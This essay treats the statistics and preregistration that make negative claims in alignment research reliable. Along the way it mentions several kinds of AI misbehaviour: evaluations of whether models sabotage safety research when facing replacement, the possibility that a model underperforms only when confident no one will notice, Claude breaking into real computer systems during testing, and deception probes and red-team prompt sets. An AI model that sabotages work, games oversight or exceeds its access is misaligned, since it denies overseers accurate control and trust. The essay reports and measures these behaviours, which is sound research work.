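# When a boundary claim in alignment research counts as defended: preregistration, replication across seeds and stable asymptotic metrics

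## What a boundary claim is and what it means to call one defended

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to check whether they do. Many of its findings are positive, such as that a model lied to a tester or that a new training method made a model less prone to flattery. Others are negative, as when a team looks for a dangerous ability and does not find it, tries several detection tools that all fail, or trains a model for longer and sees no further gain. A team makes a boundary claim when it generalizes a negative result into a statement that an effect, an ability or a method is absent, fails or stops improving within a stated scope. The scope is the set of models, methods, tasks, budgets and dates to which the claim applies.

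People act on boundary claims. A developer may release a model because its staff believe the model cannot cause a particular harm, and researchers may abandon an idea because someone reported that it does not work. But a negative result is easy to produce by accident, because a bug in the code, too few runs or a half-hearted attempt will each give the same result as a real limit. Researchers therefore need a way to decide when a boundary claim counts as defended, meaning that it is reliable enough to build on.

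### Absent effects, failing methods and breaking points

During pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a huge body of text, some of which discusses AI that turns on its makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents about misbehaving AI misbehaved more often, and documents about well-behaved AI seemed to reduce misbehaviour.

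OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) then tested the idea under conditions closer to commercial training. The team trained three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the good action, another on 230,000 in which they choose the bad one, and the third skipped the extra documents. All three then went through the same reasoning training. Their average alignment scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acts as an agent. The team claimed the effect was absent only for this model and this set of documents, and it named changes that might bring the effect back, such as using more documents or introducing them earlier in training.

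In the same experiment, the three versions ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the training documents. The gaps shrank on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were a little further from those documents. On most of the chat tests, which were further away still, the version with good examples scored about the same as the version with bad ones. A boundary claim of this type is that something works up to a point and then levels off or breaks down. Here that point is a distance from the training data, but elsewhere it may be an amount of computing power or a level of difficulty.

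A claim that a whole class of methods fails is harder to support, because the class usually includes methods that nobody has built yet. For example, probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to estimate properties such as whether the model is being deceptive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two published deception probes on honest text that resembled deception: sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a liar's lines, and a translator translating someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. This is good evidence against relying on those two probes, but much weaker evidence that probes in general cannot detect deception, since both came from one earlier study and a better probe might not share their faults.

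These claims rest on experiments rather than impossibility proofs, so a researcher can challenge one by doing what it rules out. By contrast, in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop running, so no one will find a counterexample. But the theorem covers only checkers that must answer correctly in every case. It leaves room for a checker that handles most of the programs people write and gives up on the rest. Someone challenging an argument that rests on such a proof would therefore show that the proof's assumptions do not fit the case.

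### One success against every attempt

Karl Popper built his account of science on the asymmetry between verification and refutation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, no number of observations can verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counterexample refutes it. A law of nature therefore works as a prohibition. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. Boundary claims work the same way. "No prompt makes this model reveal the password" covers every prompt, including those nobody has tried, so a single prompt that makes the model reveal the password refutes it.

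An apparent counterexample to a boundary claim may be a mistake, because the answer leaked into the training data or the grading program had a bug. A surprising success therefore needs its own checks before it counts as refuting the claim. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach under clear rules and can later overturn.

Many boundary claims also concern rates, and a single case does not refute those. A claim that a model cheats in fewer than one run in a thousand can survive one instance of cheating. Veterinary scientists, who have to certify that diseases are absent, distinguish claims of absence from claims about rates. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, calculates both the probability that the country is free of a virus and the probability that fewer than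 0.2% of herds carry it. A single infected herd would mean the country is not free of the virus, but a few infected herds would still be consistent with a rate below 0.2%.

### Absence of evidence

Experiments on AI models are noisy because chance affects the initial values of a model's weights, the order of the training data and the sampling of each answer. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices in a run, so changing the seed repeats the same experiment with different random choices. Results can shift with the seed alone, as Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, which argues for publishing more failures in machine learning.

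A test on noisy data can report an effect that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). False negatives are the main concern when establishing a boundary. A test's sensitivity, which statisticians usually call "power", is the probability that it would detect an effect of the size that matters if one existed. A test with a sensitivity of 0.8 would miss such an effect a fifth of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. The procedure behind a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

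Karl and colleagues define a negative result as a failure to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing ones. People often misread such a result as showing that the method is no better. The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) describe a bad case of this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. A trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It needed 1,800 patients according to the reported calculation, but the researchers enrolled 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the treatments really differed by the amount doctors cared about. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

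Counting up weak trials does not help defend a boundary claim either. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five showed a significant effect, so a simple count would have supported a boundary by 19 to 5, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, turns the lesson into a general requirement, building on Popper's view that only a real attempt to refute a theory can support it. Data support a hypothesis if they agree with it and if they would very probably have agreed with it less well had it been false. The trial of 100 patients agreed with "no difference", but it would very probably have done so even if there had been one.

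Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, also rejects the opposite error of treating a non-significant result as uninformative. Such a result can be strong evidence against a large effect even when it is weak evidence against a small one. In Mayo's example, researchers take 100 temperature readings from a body of water to test whether its true mean exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 1 degree, and the researchers report an excess only if the average is 152 or above. Suppose it is 151, so they report nothing. If the true mean were 153, the average would exceed 151 about 98% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the water is cooler than 153. If the true mean were 151, the average would exceed 151 only half the time, so the result gives hardly any reason to rule out an excess of one degree. A boundary claim has to name the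 smallest effect that would matter, and equivalence tests build that size into the test.

### What a failed search is worth

Altman and Bland's maxim is a warning about how strong the evidence is, and it is false if taken literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) points out that, in probability theory, if finding sabotage would make a plot more likely, finding none must make it less likely. The reduction can be large or negligible, and a short calculation gives its size.

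Let π be the probability, before the search, that the boundary holds, and let s be the sensitivity of the search. If the boundary holds, there is nothing to find and the search comes back empty, provided that it never produces a false positive. If the boundary does not hold, the search still comes back empty with probability 1 − s. The total probability of an empty search is then π + (1 − π)(1 − s). The part of it in which the boundary really holds is π, so after an empty search the probability of the boundary is

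π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

If the prior probability π is 0.5, an empty search with s = 0.2 raises it to only 0.56, while one with s = 0.95 raises it to 0.95. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 gets to 0.69 after the more sensitive search, and may reasonably ask for another. Repetition helps if the searches miss independently. Ten empty searches with s = 0.2 would then raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.90. Ten teams that all use the same badly worded prompt provide close to the evidence of a single search, because their misses are not independent.

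Mayo would not attach a probability to the hypothesis, since severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. This disagreement matters less than usual here, because both approaches depend on the chance that the search would have found a real effect. But Mayo also warns that a hypothesis can look strong merely because its one rival is weak, and this applies directly to the formula. For example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" but does very little to establish that 90% of swans are white. In the formula, the rival to the boundary is an effect of one particular size, and s is the sensitivity at that size only.

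Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, for example, calculated the probability that Sweden was free of a fox tapeworm that can cause serious disease in people. They started from a probability of 0.5, combined ten years of examinations of foxes, pigs, rodents and other animals, and arrived at 0.99 for December 2009. Their study appeared in February 2011. According to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*, the parasite was first found in Sweden that same month, and a survey of 2,985 foxes then found about 0.1% infected.

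Wahlström and colleagues had assumed that the parasite, if present, would infect 1% of foxes, and they warned that their assumed rates influenced the result. By their formula for a sample, testing 300 foxes with a test that catches 84% of infected animals gives a 92% chance of at least one detection if 1% of foxes carry the parasite, but a 22% chance if 0.1% do. The parasite may have arrived after 2009, but if it was already present and rare, the search could easily have missed it.

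Several of the conditions for defending a boundary raise s. A team needs enough data to detect the smallest effect that matters, runs with different random seeds, and measurements that continue well past the supposed limit. It should try hard to produce the effect and run a positive control, a case in which the effect is certainly present, to check that the test can detect it. Replication by other teams helps because they tend to have different blind spots.

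Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, learned in 2026 that its first scan for incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during testing had missed a case. A much wider scan later found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Because the wider scan found the known incidents, its failure to find others as severe is some evidence that there were none. But four is a small number, and the scan could still have missed a different kind of incident.

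Other conditions make the report of a search more reliable. The formula assumes that the search found nothing, but readers have only the team's report of that. If a team would dismiss the effect half the time it found it, as an unlucky seed or a grading error, its report of an empty search with s = 0.95 is only as strong as a reliable report of one with s = 0.475, and raises a probability of 0.5 to only 0.66. Preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses, methods, analysis and decision rule made before the data exist, removes much of the freedom to dismiss results this way. So does a full account of every run, including those that don't fit the claim.

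### What "defended" means

A boundary claim is defended when it has met conditions fixed in advance and survived serious attempts to overturn it. This is weaker than proof. The claim is defended only for a particular scope and up to a particular date, and it loses that status when someone overturns it within that scope and the result holds up to checking. Popper similarly thought that scientists keep well-tested theories provisionally, until someone refutes them or finds a better theory.

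Alignment research has no agreed standard under the name "defended boundary claim". Gupta and colleagues write that standards of evaluation in their part of the field are "yet to be established". They propose that researchers state whether their evidence shows that a behaviour occurs, that it has consequences for safety, or that a particular cause produces it. Their scheme mostly concerns behaviours that are present. A research program that claims an absence or a limit has to assemble its conditions for calling the claim defended from statistics, research on how science goes wrong, and machine learning practice.

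A claim can be true without being defended. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the central question, whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%". METR based its conclusion on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

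The survey also supports the objection that a label like "defended" invites researchers to protect a claim when they should be testing it. Staff read in the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help to rule a capability level in or out. One heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then went back to the five employees whose first answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone applied strong pressure, but all of these choices could bias the answers in the same direction. Popper saw the same habit on a larger scale in Marxism. In his view, it began with real predictions, and when those failed, its followers saved it with ad hoc additions. An alignment researcher can do the same by narrowing a claim's scope after a counterexample, for instance by saying that the model was too new or the prompt unfair.

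Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and a research team can follow this rule by stating before a test which results would refute its claim. The team may still narrow the claim after a counterexample, but the narrower claim is a new one and starts out undefended.

This works only to the extent that researchers must follow the conditions. Rubin (2025) argues that once a preregistered plan allows departures in response to the data, its false positive rate becomes unknown, and readers can no longer judge how severe the test was in Mayo's sense. A research program could respond by withholding defended status from any result that depends on an unplanned departure and treating that result as exploratory, a source of hypotheses for the next test. Some sound results would then take longer than they should to count as defended. People may have to act on those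 results in the meantime, which Gupta and colleagues consider acceptable as long as nobody describes uncertain evidence as settled.

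## Stating the limit and how much data it needs

A claim must be specific before a team can name the results that would refute it. "Claude does not sabotage safety research" is too vague because it has no stated scope. A testable version includes a scope, a way to measure the behaviour, and a threshold. The threshold largely determines how much data the team has to collect.

### Rewriting a vague claim

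The sentence about Claude loosely summarizes a real result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, gave four models the chance to sabotage AI safety research. The institute found no instances of sabotage.

A boundary claim should first say which model it covers. The team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A claim about the snapshot doesn't automatically cover the version Anthropic released, so it should name the snapshot.

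The claim should also define the behaviour. Sabotage here means doing a research task badly on purpose. The Opus 4.5 snapshot often openly refused to help with research it described as concerning. Open refusal is a different behaviour, so the claim should say that it doesn't count as sabotage.

The method was a simulation in which the model under test worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, while Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the computer's responses. Sonnet could also rewind the conversation and try another approach. The claim should also state how many scenarios the team ran, how many rewinds it allowed and how long people spent improving the setup.

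The team built its scenarios by combining four factors: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research might lead to the model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. These combinations make up the task distribution, and the claim covers only scenarios of this kind.

The measurement needs as much care as the model. People read a sample of the transcripts that an automated grader had flagged, and every one in the sample was a false alarm. Rewinds can also give one scenario several branches, so anyone making the claim has to specify whether sabotage counts on any branch or only on the last. Such choices can affect the result more than the effect under study does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of maths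 problems rose from 23% to 57%.

Finally, "no instances" describes what the team saw. A claim about the model needs a rate, and a date, because better ways of provoking the behaviour may appear later. The result might read:

> In fewer than 1% of scenarios drawn at random from the team's templates, the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately underperforms on a safety research task on at least one branch. People judge this by reading every transcript that the grader flags. Sonnet 4.5 plays the user and may rewind up to ten times. These methods are current as of April 2026.

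The 1% and the ten rewinds are illustrative, and Souly and colleagues claimed neither. To support this version, a team would have to draw scenarios at random, read all the flagged transcripts and show that the grader rarely misses sabotage. The last requirement is hard to meet because, as Souly and colleagues note, it is difficult to tune a grader without any confirmed cases.

### Zero successes in n trials

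Suppose each scenario is an independent trial, and call it a "success" when the behaviour appears, however unwelcome it is. If the true rate is p, the probability of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result rules out, at 95% confidence, every rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is therefore the rate at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

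Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact bounds for two common test sizes as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. The shortcut gives 15% and 6%.

Solving for n instead gives the number of trials needed for a given threshold, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials.

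The 95% describes the procedure, as with any confidence interval. To say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, the team would also need a prior probability, as in the calculation for an empty search.

A team that expects an occasional success can plan to allow one, but it has to choose this plan at the start. Ruling out a 1% success rate while allowing one success takes 473 trials. If the team runs 299 trials, sees one success and only then extends the test to 473, it has two ways to pass. At a true rate of 1%, its chance of passing by luck rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

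Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to public sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, which is good evidence against a rate of 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1%, or a thousand harmful answers per million requests of the same kind, would also get through all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

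The right standard also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who believes releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should then approve the model only if the data favour the safe hypothesis by a factor of 100. Suppose the harm rate under the safe hypothesis is half the rate under the unsafe one. A test with no harmful responses then needs 915 prompts to reach that factor if the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The second number is so large that Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence when the harm is very rare.

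All these figures assume independent trials, and prompts often aren't independent. People who build test sets commonly write a few templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If each template has m variants and the correlation between results within a template is ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. This correction is good enough for planning, but it is only approximate, so Kaur recommends modeling the correlation itself in the final analysis.

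Counting the wrong unit causes a worse form of the same problem. Kaur discusses the published safety results for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but counted prompts, so readers can't recover the rate per answer, which is the rate a user would experience. When an expert sends a model a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts one trial, because the messages all belong to a single attempt.

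### Stopping early and testing several abilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test. Evaluators start by assuming that the model succeeds at a rate of at least p₀, a safety threshold, and claim absence only if the data reject that assumption. The paper derives exact versions of the test for small samples, along with its power.

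They also propose a sequential test, which lets a team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In their analysis, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Abraham Wald developed the underlying method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

Suppose a team wants to rule out a rate of 1% or more and expects the true rate to be about 0.1%. After each trial, it calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at 0.1% than at 1%. A trial without a success multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a success multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or more, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every trial and claim the bound once the ratio reaches 20. If the ratio falls to a lower limit, also fixed in advance, the team drops the claim.

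With no successes, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 trials. The simplest fixed test needs only 299, but it fails if there is a single success, which happens 26% of the time when the true rate is 0.1%. The fixed test that allows one success needs 473 trials. The sequential test can also pass with one success, but it then needs about 255 extra trials.

Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities at once, and each test adds a chance of a false claim. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests. For ten abilities, each test gets an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 528 clean trials per ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt Simes's less strict correction, which uses each test's p-value, the probability of results at least as favourable to the claim if the true rate were exactly at the threshold. It sorts the ten p-values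 and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. A pass on its own shows only that at least one of the ten abilities is below its threshold.

The correction a team needs depends on what it plans to claim. If it will publish a separate claim for each ability that passes, it needs a correction such as Bonferroni. If it will make only one claim, that all ten abilities are below their thresholds, and will make it only if all ten tests pass, it needs no correction. If that claim is false, at least one ability is at or above its threshold, and the test for that ability would pass at most 5% of the time.

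Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing abilities were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, if a policy treats a success rate of 5% as dangerous, 50 failed attempts are too few to rule that rate out, because the upper bound is still 5.8%.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

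Other boundary claims compare two things, such as OpenAI's models trained on good and on bad examples of AI behaviour. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference, and a noisy experiment will tend not to reject that assumption.

The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, starts from the opposite assumption. The team chooses an equivalence margin Δ, the largest difference it would still call negligible, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. One test then tries to show that the difference is above −Δ, and the other that it is below +Δ. If both succeed at the 5% level, the team can claim equivalence. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ. For an observed difference d with standard error SE, in a reasonably large sample, the condition is

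|d| + 1.645 × SE < Δ.

Suppose two versions of a model differ by half a point on a safety test and the margin is 2 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the left side is 2.1 and the claim fails. With a standard error of 0.8, it is 1.8 and the claim passes. An ordinary test would show "no significant difference" in both cases. With a standard error of 0.2, an ordinary test would show a significant difference, but the claim would still pass TOST because the difference is too small to matter.

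Developers compress language models to run on cheaper hardware, and often report that the compressed model performs about as well as the original. In a preregistered audit, Singh found 16 eligible claims of equivalence in papers, model descriptions and software documentation, none of which stated a margin in advance.

One of Singh's experiments compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies were only 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. The more often the versions disagree, the more the difference in accuracy varies by chance, and the more problems the test needs. If the true difference is zero, a TOST with an 80% chance of passing needs about 8.56 × r / Δ² problems, where r is the rate of disagreement and Δ is the margin. For a margin of 2 points, that is about 3,780. Singh's figure is 2,730,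 but its formula accounts for the chance of failing only one of TOST's two one-sided tests, and the chance of passing both with that many problems is about 60%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of problems needed. A comparison between training methods also needs enough random seeds.

Two models can have the same average accuracy and still get different problems right. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons of compressed and original models. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different problems right. A team claiming that a treatment changed nothing should therefore decide whether it means the average or the individual answers.

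A team can also support a null with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. Multiplying the prior odds of no effect by this number gives the new odds. If a search with sensitivity s finds nothing, the Bayes factor in favour of the boundary is 1/(1 − s), so an empty search with a sensitivity of 0.95 multiplies the odds by 20. When the effect could have many sizes, the team has to say how plausible each size is. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation that reflects how large the effect might be.

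*Replication of null results*, by Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, applied both methods to 15 effects from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published cancer experiments. The original researchers had reported all 15 effects as null. One of the project's criteria counted a replication as successful if neither the original nor the repeat was statistically significant, and 11 of the 15 met it. TOST with a margin of 0.74 standard deviations showed equivalence in both studies for only 4 of the 15. Only 1 had a Bayes factor above 3, a common standard for substantial evidence, in both studies.

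The margin of 0.74 was generous. Pawel and colleagues note that common margins in clinical research convert to about 0.12 or 0.14 on the same scale. To get back to 11 successes, they had to raise the margin above 2 standard deviations, which would treat enormous effects as negligible. Most of the 11 had counted as successes because both experiments were too small to show anything. Under the project's criterion, a team could make almost any null result count as replicated by using very few samples.

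The two methods can also disagree. Three of the 15 effects came from an unusually large pair of studies, with 514 and 1,153 observations. Their data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero, so the Bayes factors counted against the null, but compatible with an effect too small to matter. Most boundary claims in alignment concern effects too small to matter, so TOST usually fits them better. A Bayes factor is useful when a theory predicts exactly zero, or when a team wants to say how much the data should change someone's opinion.

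### Choosing the margin

A team has to choose the TOST margin before it sees the data. Otherwise, it can calculate |d| + 1.645 × SE, choose a slightly larger margin, and pass the test however noisy the experiment was. Even a small change in the margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of designs for one type of language model. Five of the pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the measure of prediction error, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

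Bayes factors have the same weakness. Suppose the observed effect is zero with a standard error of 0.5. If the team assumes that a real effect would typically be around 0.5, the Bayes factor for the null is 1.4, which is almost no evidence. If it assumes that a real effect could easily be as large as 2, the factor is 4.1. The same data now count as substantial evidence because the team compared the null with large effects that nobody expected.

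A good margin is based on the consequences of being wrong, such as how large a change in the rate of deception would alter a decision to release a model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified its margin less directly. It treated differences of up to 5 percentage points among eight high-scoring models as negligible because the gap between those models and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points, which show how much its conclusions depend on the choice of margin. A difference that is small next to that gap could still matter to users, but because the paper gives its reasoning, readers can challenge it.

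A sensible margin won't help if the standard error is wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, tested for equivalence within 5 points using three runs per condition, but acknowledges that these runs differed only through randomness on the provider's servers and were not independent samples. The spread between them therefore leaves out other sources of error, such as the choice of problems, which makes the test too easy to pass. The paper suggests comparing results on the 5,000 individual problems, which would have been a better test and required no new runs.

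A team that didn't set a margin in time can report the smallest margin its data would pass and let readers judge whether effects of that size matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a test of whether language models can report on their own internal processing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures and calls them "exclusion bounds", because they rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible. The latter paper treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any margin a reasonable person would choose.

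Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, proposes that researchers survey independent people, such as experts or those with a stake in the question, about the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and combine the answers into a margin instead of choosing one themselves. This makes it harder to tune the margin to the result. If the data can't establish that the effect is either negligible or large enough to matter, Fitzgerald insists that researchers call the result inconclusive.

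His evidence suggests that economists need the discipline. He reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading economics journals. Depending on the test, between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed lenient equivalence tests. The typical respondent in his survey of 62 researchers considered a failure rate of 11% to 13% acceptable but expected 35% to 38%.

Alignment researchers could use the same kind of survey to ask the people who will rely on a claim how large an effect they could tolerate. Their answers may differ widely, since a developer eager to release a model and a regulator face different consequences. But the team would learn of the disagreement before the experiment and could register the margin with the rest of its plan.

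### When someone else chooses the inputs

A bound on a rate applies only to the kind of inputs the team sampled. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the rate of harm for a different mix, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. The harmful answers might all come from a type of prompt that is rare in the test but common in use. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, and the test prompts may be closer to those of real attackers.

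Tests of ability have the same gap. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, because the model may do much better on real tasks, which don't come from a standard test set.

An attacker can also keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, 299 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, whether a tester or an attacker makes them. If the team rules out a rate of 1%, the true rate could still be 0.9%, and an attacker making 299 attempts would then have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts are easy to repeat, the team has to set its threshold according to how many an attacker could make.

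It is harder still to show that no input produces the behaviour. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, proved that testers can estimate average rates from random samples without knowing anything about how the model works, but that in general they can't estimate the total number of failures this way. The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on a short block of consecutive inputs at an unknown position. The two systems give identical results unless the tester tries an input in that block.

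For example, there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If the block contains 1,001 of them, a tester who makes a million queries has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it. An attacker who knows where the block is needs only one query. The second system is very simple to build, so the tester can't dismiss it as far-fetched.

The result depends on the tester assuming little about the system. Wu and colleagues give an example in which knowing more makes testing work. If the tester knows that the system computes one of a family called parity functions, then a system computing the wrong one gives wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs, and a few random queries will almost certainly reveal the error. Nobody has shown that language models have a property that makes errors this easy to find. A team making a claim about every input therefore needs an argument about how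 the model works, in addition to its samples.

The same difficulty affects the claim about sabotage, even with no outside attacker. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. The model would then choose the occasions itself, and a random sample of scenarios might contain none of them.

A team can get closer to the real question by counting each attack campaign, rather than each prompt, as one trial. The claim might then be that a skilled tester with a week and full access to the model will fail to produce the behaviour. Nobody can run 299 such campaigns, but a good campaign provides far more evidence than a single prompt. In an example of Kaur's, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then favours the acceptable model by a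 factor of 9, and two independent failures favour it by a factor of 81. If the campaign succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models too, one failure would favour the acceptable model by a factor of only 1.5. The team therefore has to estimate both success rates, and to estimate the rate against unsafe models it needs a model known to have the dangerous ability.

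## Registering the test before the results exist

A threshold and a sample size restrain a team only if the team cannot change them after seeing the results. A preregistration records them publicly with a date. For a boundary claim, it must also record everything else the team could adjust until an effect disappeared.

### Searching for a null

In the ICML paper *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) lists 31 choices that researchers can make when running behavioural experiments on language models. They choose the model's family, version and sampling settings, how much text or how many turns it may use, and what tools and memory it has. They also choose the wording, length and order of the prompt, the tasks, and the number of samples. In analysing the results, they decide how to handle refusals and garbled answers, and which outcome measures, statistical tests and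 rules for excluding data to use. They also decide which models and prompts to report and whether to mention the pilot studies.

Experiments on people involve many of the same choices as experiments on AI agents, but each new version takes time and money. Standard machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave researchers fewer choices. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents combine the problems of both, because researchers have many choices and can try another version in seconds for a few cents, leaving no trace of it in the published paper.

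To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just seen. People asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles, for example, will usually guess a greater length than people asked whether it is longer than 500. The experiment combined nine models from three families, three system prompts (background instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions.

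Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means that the anchor had no effect and a positive number means that the estimates moved towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ran from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who chose which versions to report could conclude that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or do the reverse. The researcher could even report the same finding in three models from different families, which would look like a robustness check.

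The range probably overstates how much freedom a careful researcher has. It combines the effects of arbitrary choices, such as the outlier rule, real differences between models and questions, and sampling noise, and Vaccaro does not separate them. Averaging over the five questions would leave fewer extreme results to pick from. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

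Most warnings about this kind of freedom concern researchers who want to find an effect, but a researcher who expects a limit can use the same choices to find nothing. Finding nothing may even be easier, since a vague prompt, a tight cap on answer length or a crude score will tend to hide an effect.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from earlier research on how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because so few posts do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts accounts for only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could report the first figure to argue that online popularity is predictable, or the second to argue that prediction soon hits a limit.

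The formula for an empty search shows how much this freedom weakens the evidence. Suppose that the team tries ten versions of a search, each with a sensitivity of 0.95, and reports any version that finds nothing. If the effect is real and the versions miss independently, all ten will detect it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. That is the sensitivity of the whole procedure, so its empty result raises the probability of the boundary from 0.5 to only 0.71, compared with 0.95 for a single search. With fifty versions, the probability rises only to 0.52. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the equivalent for positive findings, showing that a statistically significant result stops being evidence as the search through versions grows without limit.

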